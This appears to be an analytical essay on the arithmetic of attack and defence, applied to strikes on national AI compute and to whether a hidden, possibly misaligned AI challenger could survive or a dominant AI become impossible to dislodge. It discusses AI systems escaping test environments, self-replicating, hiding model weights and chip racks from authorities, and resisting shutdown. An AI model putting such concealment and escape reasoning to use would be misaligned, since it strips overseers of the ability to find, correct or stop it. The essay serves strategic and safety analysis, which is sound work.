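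Such a high value could be reasonable, because a country that runs out of ammunition may lose the war, and no amount of earlier peacetime production would make up for that. Dispersal might also deter an attack. Historians can't tell whether the Third Front did, because they don't know whether either enemy would have attacked without it.

Some factories later paid to move again. *Ordinary Life within an Extraordinary Project* (Kendall, 2025) describes six factories built on the outskirts of Guiyang so that Third Front enterprises could leave their mountain valleys in the early 1990s.

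Most scholars consider the programme an economic mistake, but it helped some of the places that received the factories. Fan and Zou (2017), in *Industrialization from Scratch*, compared areas using the planners' criteria for choosing sites. Two decades after the programme ended, places that had received more investment had a larger and more productive private sector. This is good evidence of a local benefit, but it doesn't show that the country gained, since the same money would also have built factories and trained workers elsewhere.

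### Repairing Russian refineries

Ukraine has repeatedly sent long-range drones against Russian oil refineries, often attacking the same refinery again after it was repaired. Reuters calculated in August 2025 that recent attacks had shut about 17 per cent of Russia's refining capacity. That November it reported that refineries had processed only about 3 per cent less oil over the year. They had used spare equipment and made repairs quickly.

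The two figures cover different periods, but they show why closed capacity is a poor measure of lost output. If repairs take two months, the formula for repeated hits implies that an attacker must hit each refinery about ten months after it reopens to keep 17 per cent of them closed. To keep half closed, the attacker must hit each one two months after it reopens, which takes three times as many successful attacks a year.

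Ukraine's attacks still caused petrol shortages in several Russian regions and led the government to restrict exports. Russia avoided a larger fall in output partly because it normally refines more fuel than it uses and had idle equipment. A country whose refineries all ran at full capacity would have lost output with the first successful attack. Repeated repairs may use up spare parts that Russia can't easily import, in which case each round of repairs would take longer than the last.

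### The replacement arithmetic

Suppose a defender adds an amount of capacity, b, each month, and an attacker then destroys a tenth of everything standing. If capacity is 9b after one attack, the next month's additions bring it to 10b, and the next attack removes b and brings it back to 9b. It stays there for as long as both sides continue. In general,

capacity after each attack = b × (1 − share destroyed) / share destroyed

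The defender keeps three months' additions (3b) if the attacker destroys a quarter of the capacity each month, and one month's additions (b) if the attacker destroys half.

The number of factories a country starts with affects how long its capacity takes to decline, but not the level at which it settles. A country that builds two factories a month and loses a tenth of its factories each month will end up with 18. If it starts with 100, it has about 41 left after a year. If it starts with 1,000, it has about 295, and the war may end before it gets close to 18.

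Once the defender's capacity stops changing, the attacker destroys as much each month as the defender builds, so the attacker's monthly spending divided by the defender's equals the cost-exchange ratio, R. If destroying a factory costs $50 million and building one costs $100 million, R is 0.5. A defender who builds two factories a month then spends $200 million, and the attacker spends $100 million. If the defender can repair a damaged factory for $25 million instead of replacing it, R rises to 2.

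The attacker also has to keep paying for attacks. If it stops for a year, the defender's capacity grows from 9b to 21b. One very destructive attack does more harm in the first few months than a weaker campaign that never ends, but can therefore have less effect in the long run.

The formula assumes that the attacker destroys the same share of factories each month, however many there are. This is reasonable if the attacker has plenty of weapons and has to search for its targets. An attacker who knows where the factories are may instead be limited by its supply of weapons. If it can destroy three factories a month, it will eventually eliminate the industry of a defender who builds two a month, but a defender who builds four will keep gaining factories.

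### Chokepoints

The same arithmetic can be misleading when factories depend on one another. A chokepoint is a stage of production concentrated in so few sites that losing them stops the whole chain. If 1,000 assembly plants all need a part that only two factories make, destroying those two factories eventually stops as much production as destroying all 1,000 plants.

American planners thought they had found one in German ball bearings. About half of Germany's supply came from factories around Schweinfurt. On 17 August 1943, 200 bombers attacked them, and in September production there was 35 per cent of its earlier level, according to the US Strategic Bombing Survey. If the rest of the industry carried on as before, Germany lost about a third of its bearing production that month.

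The Americans also lost 36 of the 200 bombers in August and 62 of 228 in a second attack on 14 October. At the October loss rate of 27 per cent per mission, a force would have about a fifth of its aircraft left after five missions. The Americans suspended unescorted deep attacks, which gave the Germans time to recover.

German aircraft production never ran short of bearings because manufacturers had large stocks, engineers redesigned equipment to use fewer bearings, and factories elsewhere increased output. With hindsight, the US Strategic Bombing Survey suggested that aircraft-engine plants and a few specialised foundries would have been better targets. That may be right, although the planners who chose Schweinfurt were just as confident that bearings were a good target.

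Destroying a supposed chokepoint stops production only if rebuilding it takes longer than stocks and substitutes last. The owner can therefore protect a whole industry by storing parts or duplicating a few factories. If two factories worth $1 billion each supply an industry worth $100 billion, building a third factory would cost 1 per cent of the industry's value. Duplicating the assembly plants would cost far more and wouldn't remove the chokepoint.

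AI chips would be harder to replace than bearings. About ten factories in the world make the most advanced chips or package them with their memory, many of them in Taiwan. A new factory takes roughly two to four years to build and needs machines that only a few companies can supply. Storing several years' worth of chips would be extremely expensive, and the chips would become outdated. Losing the factories would stop compute from growing, but the chips already in data centres would keep running existing AI systems.

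Lawfare suggests that China might take an interest in this chokepoint if its leaders concluded that the United States was close to a breakthrough in AI. They could then try to slow the United States down, just as it has tried to slow China by restricting chip exports.

### A model of strikes on American and Chinese compute

Some strategists expect governments to deter one another from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage the leading project. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. It can work only if sabotage would delay the project long enough. One quantitative model estimates the delay if the United States or China attacked the other's compute.

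The model starts with the amount of "effective" compute needed to train a superhuman AI researcher or a superintelligence, meaning an AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks. Effective compute counts improvements in software as well as hardware. If a better method halves the processing needed for the same result, the same chips provide twice as much effective compute.

It then combines three inputs: a forecast of global chip supply by the researcher Romeo Dean, Epoch AI's data on large clusters, and the AI Futures Project's model of how additional compute speeds up software research. China's share of the world's compute falls from about 14 per cent at the start to 9 per cent by the time of the attack, on the assumption that foreign chips become harder for it to get. The simulation removes some compute or chip production and calculates how much later the defender reaches the target.

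The smallest strikes hit either the largest data centres or the chip supply chain. Destroying even 90 per cent of a country's compute once causes only a short delay, because chip factories soon replace the loss. Destroying the factories early in the race causes a delay nearly ten times as long at its peak. Medium strikes hit both, which barely lengthens the longest delay but keeps strikes effective until later in the race. In the largest strikes, the attacker destroys 90 per cent of the defender's compute and then 90 per cent of whatever the defender adds each month.

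The timing of an attack matters because a country close to its target has already installed most of the chips it needs. Suppose hardware and software each double effective compute every year, so together they quadruple it. A project that needs 64 times its present effective compute will reach its target in three years. If an attack stops all chip production and software keeps improving at the same rate, the project takes six years, a delay of three. If the attack comes three months before the target, the project needs only 1.4 times the effective compute it has by then. Software alone would take six months to provide that instead of three, so the delay is three months. In practice, software would probably improve more slowly after an attack, since researchers need compute for their experiments.

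In the model, no strike in the last year before superintelligence causes a delay of more than three years. Across all scenarios, the author suggests thinking of a delay of one to five years, and argues that governments would take a great risk by relying on such attacks to keep a rival from ever building superintelligence.

### Pooling the compute that survives

The defender can shorten the delay by diverting compute from less urgent uses. In the model, a government can give the leading company 90% of all surviving compute and of any built later, and the company then uses it only for AI research.

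Suppose the leading company has 20 per cent of its country's compute and its customers use 37 per cent of that, the share the model assumes at the start. This leaves the company 12.6 per cent of the national total for research. An attack then destroys 80 per cent of the country's compute, and the government gives the company nine-tenths of what remains. The company now has 18 per cent of the original total, over 40 per cent more than it had for research before the attack. If the attack had destroyed 90 per cent, the company would have 9 per cent, and its research compute would have fallen by 29 per cent instead of 90.

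In the model, pooling nearly cancels the delay from a medium strike. After some of the smaller strikes on the supply chain, the leading company ends up further ahead than it would have been without an attack. A Chinese blockade of Taiwan might therefore speed up the leading American project if it frightened the government into pooling compute. Banks, hospitals and other businesses would then lose most of the computing they depend on, and a government might be unwilling to continue that for long.

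A defender can also save its research. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* considers a country that breaks an international AI agreement and copies its model weights and research findings elsewhere just before others destroy its data centres. That country would have a large head start in the race to rebuild, because it would only have to replace the hardware.

Such an attack would be very difficult. The model's author expects it to involve several dozen targets, many on the mainland of a nuclear-armed rival, and some would need several separate hits. China would have to destroy more sites than the United States would, with forces less able to operate far from home. Attacking the factories that make American chips would also damage China's own supply, because it imports or smuggles in many of the same chips.

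### What happens if chip production falls too

The delay from destroying 90 per cent of compute is small only if the defender keeps adding chips as planned. Suppose a country's compute would have doubled in the coming year without an attack. If it loses 90 per cent of its compute but its chip supply continues unchanged, it will be back to its original level in about 11 months. If the number of new chips is instead proportional to the compute it still has, it has to double from a tenth of the original amount, which takes 3.3 doublings, or 3.3 years.

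The table applies both assumptions to a country trying to reach a certain amount of compute. It leaves out improvements in software.

| Time to the target without an attack | Delay if chip supply continues | Delay if supply depends on surviving compute |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 10 months | 40 months |
| 1 year | 6 months | 40 months |
| 2 years | 3.5 months | 40 months |
| 3 years | 2 months | 40 months |

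If chip supply continues, an early attack causes only a short delay because later additions are much larger than the loss. But if supply depends on surviving compute, the country stays 40 months behind no matter how long it has to recover.

Today the first assumption is closer to the truth. A chip factory in Taiwan can keep working after an attack on data centres in Texas. But companies that have lost most of their data centres have also lost most of the AI revenue that would help pay for new chips, and investors and insurers may refuse to fund replacements while attacks are likely. If a lack of funding halved the supply of chips, the country would need about 18 months instead of 11 to get back to its original level. The model's author recognises this problem and assumes that the government would provide the money if private investors didn't.

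An attacker can also cause the longer delay by continuing to strike. If it destroys 90 per cent of existing compute and then 90 per cent of everything added, the defender always has a tenth of what it would have had. If compute would otherwise double every year, the defender is again 40 months behind. This is why the largest strikes in the model work so much better than a single one, although software progress and pooling recover some of the lost time.

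The second assumption would become more realistic if AI systems took over designing chips, running factories and building data centres. Destroying 90 per cent of the compute would then also remove most of the workforce that could replace it. People could take back some of this work only if they still had the skills and equipment.

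## Could a much smaller AI challenger survive?

If AI systems came to run most factories, research and weapons, an AI-run power with a large industrial base (the incumbent) could end up at war with a much smaller one (the challenger). Either could be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers didn't intend and most people would reject. A challenger with a hundredth of the incumbent's resources can't outproduce it, but might protect enough of its own resources to survive.

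The argument that it could survive has five premises:

1. The cost-exchange ratio, R, for the challenger's assets is higher than the spending ratio.
2. Enough of those assets stay hidden from the incumbent or are too hard for it to hit.
3. The assets still do useful work where they are, with enough power, chips and spare parts.
4. The incumbent is unwilling or unable to destroy whole areas to get at them.
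5. The incumbent's sensors and weapons don't improve faster than the challenger's protection.

These premises overlap. R is high mainly when the incumbent can't find the assets and won't destroy everything around them, and it stays high only if protection keeps improving. The need for useful work is a separate condition, because a challenger could make its computers very safe by burying them switched off but would gain nothing from them.

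### How high R would have to be

Suppose the incumbent has 100 times the challenger's resources and spends 5 per cent of them on attack, while the challenger spends half of its own on protection. For every $1 billion the challenger has, it spends $500 million on protection and the incumbent spends $5 billion on attack. The spending ratio is 10, so none of the challenger's assets survive unless R exceeds 10. Half survive if R is 20, and 90 per cent survive if R is 100.

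The table gives the R that the challenger has to exceed if either side changes its share.

| Incumbent's share spent on attack | Challenger spends 10% on protection | Challenger spends 25% | Challenger spends 50% | Challenger spends 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 4 | 2 | 1.25 |
| 5% | 50 | 20 | 10 | 6.25 |
| 20% | 200 | 80 | 40 | 25 |
| 40% | 400 | 160 | 80 | 50 |

A challenger that already spends half its resources on protection could only halve the R it needs, even by spending everything. The incumbent can raise its spending by a much larger factor. The United States spent about a tenth of its output on its armed forces in the early 1960s and roughly 40 per cent at the peak of the Second World War. An incumbent that thought its existence was at stake might also spend 40 per cent, and R would then have to exceed 80. But an incumbent that feels safe has better uses for its resources,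 and it may have other rivals to watch.

Few forms of protection have reached an R of 10, even on paper.

| Protection | R |
|---|---|
| Missile defence of American industry (1964 estimates) | 0.05 to 0.31 |
| Superhard missile silos | About 0.8 |
| Empty shelters around each MX missile | Up to 2.7 |
| Ukrainian interceptor drones | Nearly 6, or 0.6 if they have to cover ten routes |
| A mobile launcher with 30 minutes' warning | 11, or 1.1 if ten launchers share a garrison |
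| A submarine ten days out of port | 220 |

The submarine figure assumes that the submarine and its missiles cost $4 billion, and that the attacker needs 110,000 weapons at $8 million each to cover the sea where the submarine might be. An attacker that could track the submarine would need only one or two weapons.

Most of these figures are calculations about attacks that never took place. R may have exceeded 10 in wartime, during the 1991 Scud hunt. If the coalition spent $12.5 million for each of ten launchers its aircraft destroyed, and a launcher cost Iraq $1 million, R was 12.5.

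The launchers and the submarine do well because the attacker doesn't know where they are. This protection can fail suddenly, as it would have for the MX shelters if the Soviet Union had learned which ones held missiles. Large data centres do much worse. In the one-gigawatt example, neither splitting a site nor burying it raised R above 0.4 against missiles. The challenger can therefore expect an R above 10 only for things it can move or hide, and whether those are enough for it to survive depends on what it needs to keep.

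### Copies, running systems and industry

A challenger could survive as stored copies of its model weights, as a running system, or as a growing industrial base.

The challenger can protect copies of its weights cheaply, since a full set fits on a drive costing around $100. If it hides 1,000 drives and the incumbent has to spend $10,000 to find each one, R is 100. The incumbent also can't tell when it has found every copy. Training leaves copies on many chips and in many saved versions. In *The Closing Window*, a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett (2026) calls proving that a developer has deleted every copy an unsolved problem.

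But a file on a drive can't plan, earn money or repair anything until someone loads it onto chips. It also becomes outdated. Barnett cites estimates that better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the lowest rate, after five years the incumbent could train an equally capable system with 1/243 of the compute.

Running an AI system takes chips and electricity, but far less of both than creating it. According to Barnett, a model that needed 10,000 to 100,000 chips for training can run on just a few. Epoch AI puts the price of a 72-chip rack at $3 million. Buying and hiding 100 racks might therefore cost $400 million, including $1 million per rack for concealment. To keep R below 10, the incumbent would have to find and destroy the racks for less than $40 million each.

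Whether an AI system could keep itself running without its owners' help is still uncertain. Albeu's *Mungesa e qasjes së qëndrueshme në serverë pengon agjentët e IA-së*, an Albanian summary of a TechCrunch article, reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81 per cent of laboratory tests of self-copying, compared with 6 per cent for Claude Opus 4. In separate tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, models could do some of the necessary tasks but struggled to pass identity checks and to keep copies running for long. Researchers still consider getting steady access to servers, and the money to pay for them, important obstacles.

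*Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) notes that AI agents have already broken out of test environments and into other organisations' systems, but describes full escape as hypothetical. *What Happens When AI Starts Self-Replicating?* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that Anthropic expects small models will soon be able to spread as slow networks that are hard to eradicate. Such a network could last for years and still achieve little. A network with 100 racks would have about 1/500 of the 51,000 in a single ten-gigawatt cluster.

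An industrial base needs mines, power stations, machine tools and chip factories, which the challenger can neither copy nor easily hide. A new process that made advanced chips without today's few huge factories would help a challenger more than any likely improvement in camouflage. Barnett thinks such a process is unlikely in the near term, because new manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature.

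Growing also requires a higher R than surviving. Suppose either side could double its resources in a year by reinvesting everything. A challenger that spends half its resources on protection and reinvests the rest grows by 50 per cent before losses. To avoid shrinking, it has to keep at least two-thirds of its assets through each year's attacks, which requires an R of at least 30 if the spending ratio is 10.

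### Staying hidden while doing useful work

According to Barnett, governments might fail to find computing hardware because smuggled chips leave no formal records, governments may stockpile chips before a ban, and armed forces may refuse to let inspectors into secret data centres. The number of missing chips matters more than their share of the total. If the world had 20 million advanced chips and governments could account for 99 per cent of them, the other 200,000 would still be twice Barnett's upper figure for the number needed to train a leading model.

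*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), an earlier paper that Barnett co-wrote, considers how authorities might track down a rogue AI, one operating outside human control. They could find and shut off the machines fairly easily if the AI had spread to only a few data centres, but finding every copy might be effectively impossible if many were running on personal computers.

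But personal computers make a poor base for a challenger. Their owners can switch them off or replace them, and ordinary internet connections are too slow for training large models by the usual method. Most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, as Barnett acknowledges. A challenger that uses a data centre gets much more work done but gives the incumbent a large, fixed target.

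Hiding and working therefore tend to conflict. A computer that runs experiments, earns money or directs factories needs power, produces heat and communicates with the outside world. Each new supplier or customer also gives the incumbent another chance to notice the challenger. A challenger may be able to hide a small research group for a long time, but it can't manufacture millions of robots without buying or mining the materials.

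A lack of spare parts would weaken the challenger more slowly. If a tenth of its chips fail each year and it can't replace them, 35 per cent are left after ten years. Better software could more than make up for this. At the lowest rate of software progress Barnett cites, the challenger's effective compute would still be 2.7 times as large each year as the year before, even as its stock of chips shrank. However, those estimates come from an industry that can test ideas on enormous clusters. A hidden group would probably improve more slowly unless it could obtain the incumbent's discoveries.

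### Karnofsky's case for AI headquarters

In the Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, argues that hidden AI systems could survive and go on to defeat humanity. He imagines systems with roughly human abilities coordinating to overthrow humanity, and asks whether they could succeed, leaving aside why they would try.

He starts by assuming that training the first such system takes 10^30 calculations and that running one copy takes 10^14 per second. The compute used for training could therefore run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years. It could instead run about 300 million copies for a year, more than 100 times the number of people in the American armed forces. The copies could then earn money and rent more computers.

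People could respond by switching off the servers. Karnofsky accepts that this would make things harder for the AI systems, because most servers are in a few places. He thinks the systems would therefore try to acquire one or more "AI headquarters", property where they could run computers and factories safe from shutdown. Human allies might officially own the property. A relatively small headquarters could house a huge AI population, and the systems could also spread across several sites. By the time people understood the danger, they might hesitate to attack, as governments today hesitate to attack many small countries.

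Karnofsky also considers a world in which people run few AI systems. A single escaped system could then find plenty of computers to rent or break into, with little competition from other AIs. He thinks this might be the more dangerous case.

Karnofsky's essay shows how much a small headquarters could do, but its main scenario doesn't involve a much smaller challenger. If AI systems throughout the economy join the revolt, people may have fewer resources than the AIs. If most of those systems keep working for people, a fugitive AI with a ten-thousandth of the training compute could run 30,000 copies, about as many workers as a large company has, against hundreds of millions working for people. Karnofsky's conclusion therefore depends more on whether AI systems coordinate than on whether one group can find a safe place to work. He presents the scenarios as speculative examples rather than forecasts.

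### Destroying the area around a hidden challenger

An incumbent that can't find the challenger might attack the whole area where the challenger could be. Suppose ten hidden sites, each costing $1 billion to add, are in a region that would take $5 billion of weapons to destroy. The attack would cost the incumbent $500 million per site, so R would be 0.5. If it would also destroy $500 billion of the incumbent's own property, the cost per site would rise to $50.5 billion and R to about 50. Hiding among the incumbent's assets can protect the challenger far better than concrete, at least until the incumbent moves those assets.

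A human-led incumbent would also have to consider the people living there. In the RAND study *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examines how the United States might respond if a rogue AI had spread around the world and posed an imminent, catastrophic threat. He considers three responses the country might be able to carry out quickly and alone: detonating nuclear weapons in space to disable electronics, shutting down the internet, and using specialised AI tools to hunt the rogue system or compete with it for computers.

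Vermeer concludes that none of these options is likely to be reliable. The explosions could do massive damage to the power supply and other essential services, and nuclear-armed countries might mistake them for an attack. An internet shutdown would severely disrupt society and at best contain the rogue AI, which people would then have to eradicate by some other means without the internet. He considers AI tools somewhat more promising because they could use whole data centres, while the rogue AI would be limited to scattered machines. But such tools are speculative, and an effective one might itself escape control. He recommends planning with other countries in advance and, above all, preventing such a crisis.

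Vermeer's study supports the premise that a human-led incumbent would hold back, but it doesn't show that a fugitive would survive a long campaign. He deliberately considered only actions with global reach, leaving out local measures such as cutting power to particular data centres. Thousands of local actions might work slowly even if one drastic action wouldn't, and he suggests that prepared, coordinated responses could make them possible.

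*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives a more general reason why switching a system off may not be enough. Shutdown works if people notice the danger in time, can reach the computers and can stop them without causing something worse. But by the time they shut the AI down, other systems or people may already be acting on what it produced, and they could continue without it.

A misaligned incumbent may have no reason to spare people. It would still lose any property it destroyed, but if it had moved its own factories out of a city, it could bombard that city in search of the challenger at little loss to itself.

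### Keeping protection ahead of detection

A challenger can respond to better sensors with better disguises, and if Geist is right, AI will help the challenger at least as much as it helps the incumbent. It also has fewer sites to disguise than the incumbent has places to inspect.

Still, the challenger has to stay hidden every year, and a single new detection method could expose all its assets at once. If the incumbent has a 5 per cent chance each year of finding such a method, the challenger's chance of staying hidden for 20 years is 36 per cent. If the challenger divides its assets between two kinds of hiding place, each with the same independent risk, the chance that at least one stays secret rises to 59 per cent. This helps only if each group can survive and work without the other.

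An incumbent with 100 times the resources can also search for several detection methods at once. An American submarine's warhead was unlikely to destroy a hardened silo in 1985 but likely to do so by 2017. If AI made weapons research ten times faster, those 32 years of progress would take about three. The challenger's researchers would speed up too, but each time they found a weakness, the challenger would have to rebuild or move its sites. The premise that the challenger can keep up is therefore easier to accept for a war of months than for one of decades.

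### An aligned latecomer or a misaligned fugitive

The challenger might be an AI system that wants to protect people from a misaligned incumbent already in control of most industry. It would have to protect the people as well as its computers, and people need food and can't be stored as files. If half of its protection budget went to shelters and supplies for them, the R it needed for its other assets would rise from 10 to 20. It would also have to build its base while the incumbent was watching, and couldn't count on the incumbent being reluctant to destroy cities. Many people might willingly help it, which would make its work easier but its secrets harder to keep.

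A misaligned fugitive AI facing human-led forces doesn't have to protect civilians and can wait for years, while its opponents care who gets hurt. They may also struggle to establish who is attacking them. In an exercise described in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants acting as senior American officials responded to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. A key need that emerged was to identify who was responsible before shaping an international response.

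A series of American technology failures in November 2026 was a small example of this problem. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that the Homeland Security secretary passed on an unnamed contact's suspicion that a superintelligence was responsible, but said he was 98 per cent certain the failures weren't cyberattacks. Officials and companies blamed technical faults and reported no evidence of malicious activity.

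In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He was responding to a July incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. ABC News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026) quotes security specialists who were less alarmed by what the agents had done. Vishal Misra, of Columbia University, said that the agents had done what OpenAI trained them to do and that the company's security was extremely lax. His criticism of OpenAI is fair, but it doesn't show that a more capable system would be easy to remove.

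Human-led forces could also keep most new chips away from the fugitive, so the gap in computing power would widen every year. The fugitive might not be able to close the gap by designing a better successor either. *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI* describes a misaligned system that flees because it can't be sure a successor would share its goals. Such a system could still copy itself, but it would have to give up some improvements or risk creating a new rival. This limit would disappear if the system learned how to pass on its goals reliably.

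Measures that make compute harder to hide would affect both kinds of challenger. Barnett recommends requiring new chips to report their location, which would help governments find a fugitive AI. But a misaligned system that later took control of those governments or their tracking system could use the same reports to find an aligned challenger. Whether tracking makes people safer depends partly on which side is likely to become the incumbent.

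### Survival without victory

A surviving challenger may be able to bargain with the incumbent, threaten retaliation or wait for it to make a mistake. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) treat resilience similarly in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, a proposal for American policy during the development of AI that can do most human work. They want the United States to avoid disaster and keep its options open, and they say explicitly that theirs is not a strategy for winning the race.

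A challenger that waits falls further behind, because money spent on protection can't be spent on growth. Suppose again that either side could double in a year by reinvesting everything. The incumbent spends 5 per cent on attack and grows by 95 per cent a year. The challenger spends half on protection and grows by 50 per cent, even if the attacks destroy nothing. After five years the incumbent has about 370 times the challenger's resources instead of 100 times, and R has to exceed 37 instead of 10. The challenger can catch up only if the incumbent stops growing or the challenger finds a much better way to use its resources.

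To dislodge the incumbent, the challenger also has to attack. If it moves half of its resources from protection to attack, and the incumbent spends 5 per cent of its own on protection, the ratio of attack to protection spending is only 0.1. Some of the incumbent's assets would then survive if R were above 0.1. Even superhard silos and most of the 1964 missile defences would have met that condition.

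## Could a dominant AI become impossible to dislodge?

A dominant AI can buy the same shelters, decoys and interceptors as its challenger, and many more of them. Most people would be glad it was safe from attack if it were working for their benefit, but if it were misaligned, they might never be able to remove it.

### Three grades of safety

An incumbent is untouchable if no attack reaches the assets it depends on. It is robust if some attacks get through but it keeps working. It is recoverable if an attack can cripple it but it recovers before a rival can take advantage.

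American industry was almost untouchable in the Second World War because enemy bombers couldn't reach it. It lost that safety when the Soviet Union built long-range bombers and missiles. German aircraft production withstood bombing until the autumn of 1944. The bombing reduced output to about a quarter below its potential, but the factories kept working.

Whether an incumbent is recoverable depends on its rival as well as on its repairs. Suppose an attack stops everything the incumbent does while the challenger carries on growing. The challenger draws level once it has doubled often enough to make up the difference in size, so

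longest safe recovery time = challenger's doubling time × log₂(incumbent's size / challenger's size)

A challenger with a hundredth of the incumbent's resources has to double them 6.6 times to catch up. If each doubling takes a year, the incumbent has more than six years to recover, but only one year if the challenger is half its size. The delays of one to five years in the model of strikes on compute would let the larger challenger match or overtake the incumbent, but not the smaller one. If AI-run factories could double every month, the incumbent would have about six and a half months against the smaller challenger and one month against the larger one.

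The formula leaves out further attacks during the rebuilding and any damage the incumbent does in return. In a July 2026 paper on accidents caused by AI, RAND suggests that even a modest advantage in resilience could help a country that lost the race to advanced AI pull ahead afterwards.

### The argument in five premises

The argument that an incumbent could become impossible to dislodge has five premises:

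1. Its larger budget buys every form of protection at once.
2. The effects of those protections multiply.
3. It has no chokepoint left that it can't duplicate.
4. Rivals can't get around its protection against missiles by sabotage, hacking or threats to other assets.
5. No challenger can strike before the protection is complete.

### What a larger budget buys

An incumbent with 100 times the challenger's money probably has about 100 times as many sites to protect, so its walls aren't 100 times as thick. Its advantage is that the challenger has to spread a small attack budget over many targets. An attacker with 200 missiles can fire all of them at a country with one data centre, but only two at each data centre in a country with 100.

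Some costs per unit do fall with size, since designing a decoy costs the same whether the owner builds ten or ten thousand. But some forms of protection are incompatible. A lorry can't carry a thick concrete roof, and radars and interceptor launchers around a secret site would show an attacker that it was valuable. The incumbent can therefore buy every form of protection for its industry as a whole, but it can't give all of them to every asset.

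A larger budget also doesn't always speed up weapons development. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) gives the example of America's Columbia-class submarine. Construction of the first submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and the Navy plans to use the class until late in the century. Even modest changes to a nuclear warhead typically take a decade. If AI speeds up weapons research, a rival might find ways to defeat such systems faster than their owner can modify them. An AI-run incumbent would presumably build faster too, but it would still have to prepare for weapons that hadn't been invented yet.

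### Combining hardening, decoys and interception

When a defender combines several forms of protection, their costs add but their effects can multiply. Suppose one $5 million missile can destroy a site. Hardening the site costs $100 million and raises the number of hits needed to four. Nine decoys at $20 million each give the attacker ten places to hit instead of one. Interceptors and a radar cost $120 million and stop 80 per cent of missiles, so the attacker must fire five for each hit.

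With all three in place, the attacker needs four hits at each of ten aim points and five missiles for each hit, or 200 missiles. The interceptors protect only the real site, but the attacker doesn't know which one that is, so it has to allow for interceptors at all ten, as with the defended MX shelters.

| Protection | Missiles needed | Attacker's cost | Defender's cost | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
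| Hardening only | 4 | $20 million | $100 million | 0.2 |
| Decoys only | 10 | $50 million | $180 million | 0.28 |
| Interceptors only | 5 | $25 million | $120 million | 0.21 |
| All three | 200 | $1 billion | $400 million | 2.5 |

None of the three is a good purchase alone, but together they cost the attacker $2.50 for each dollar the defender spends.

Now suppose the decoys and interceptors depend on the same computer network, which the decoys use to imitate the real site's signals and the interceptors use to aim. An intruder who identifies the real site and shuts the network down needs only four missiles, which cost $20 million. Even if the intrusion costs another $50 million, R drops from 2.5 to about 0.18. If 100 sites share the network, one intrusion exposes them all. Destroying them costs about $2 billion instead of $100 billion, and R is 0.05.

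If the decoys and interceptors had separate networks, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of failing in a given year, both would fail in the same year 1 per cent of the time. If they shared one such network, both would fail together 10 per cent of the time. An attacker who can detect the failure can wait for a year when both are down instead of facing the average level of protection. The incumbent can reduce this risk by using different designs and suppliers at different sites, but it gives up some of the savings from building one design in bulk.

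### When both sides spend more

Even if prices stay the same, R can change as budgets grow. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) examine what happens when attacker and defender increase their spending together in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* One of their measures, roughly the inverse of R, is the defender's spending divided by the minimum the attacker must spend to succeed.

In one model of an invasion, the advantage can shift between attacker and defender. Suppose a border has ten crossing points, each with room for 1,000 soldiers, and the attacker loses two soldiers for every defender it overcomes. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its army evenly.

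Suppose a defender spreads its soldiers evenly over ten crossings, each crossing has room for 1,000 attackers, and each defender stops two attackers. If each side has 1,000 soldiers, the attacker sends them all to one crossing, meets 100 defenders and gets 800 soldiers through. If each side has 3,000, the attacker fills three crossings and gets 400 through at each, or 1,200 in total. But if each side has 5,000, the attacker meets 500 defenders at every crossing and gets nobody through. Extra soldiers on both sides help the attacker at first, because it can concentrate its soldiers at a few crossings while the defender has to cover all ten, but eventually the defender has enough to block every crossing.

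Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that missile defence ever reaches this point. In the model they use, the expected number of hits is the number of missiles, times the leakage rate, times the chance that an unstopped missile hits. If every unstopped missile hits and two interceptors per missile keep leakage at 4 per cent, ten missiles score an average of 0.4 hits. A thousand missiles score an average of 40, even though the defender fires 2,000 interceptors. A warship that sinks after two hits is therefore much less safe in the larger battle. Crowding more interceptors into the sky probably wouldn't help, because they would interfere with one another.

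Drones can hover, coordinate their movements and attack several targets in turn, so a large enough defensive swarm might eventually close every gap. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider this plausible but far from certain.

An incumbent's industry, however, is spread over many factories. If the number of factories grows a hundredfold along with both budgets, the 40 hits are spread across all of them, and the average damage to each stays the same. The danger is greatest for anything whose number doesn't grow with the industry.

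### Chokepoints that copying can't remove

Building more factories doesn't help if they all depend on the same chokepoint, and AI has chokepoints today. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that a powerful state could cut off the supply of top AI hardware for months or even years because its production chain is so easy to disrupt. This weakness needn't be permanent, since a rich incumbent could build more chip factories and stockpile the machines they need, but it would first have to find every chokepoint. The planners who targeted Germany's ball-bearing factories had studied the industry closely and still overestimated how much depended on them. An incumbent could make the opposite mistake and overlook a part that everything depends on. It could look for such parts by closing one factory at a time and watching what else stops.

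The AI itself may be harder to duplicate safely. If copies of one model run every factory, an input that makes one copy fail will probably make the others fail too, so adding copies doesn't reduce the risk. Using several different models would reduce it, but they might come to disagree about goals. A misaligned incumbent that couldn't be sure of passing on its goals to different models might prefer to keep using copies of itself and accept the risk.

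### Getting around the protection

In 1940 Germany invaded France by going around the Maginot Line, a string of fortifications along France's eastern border. France hadn't extended the line along the Belgian border, apparently in part because of the cost. Missile defences have a similar weakness if a rival can enter through the software.

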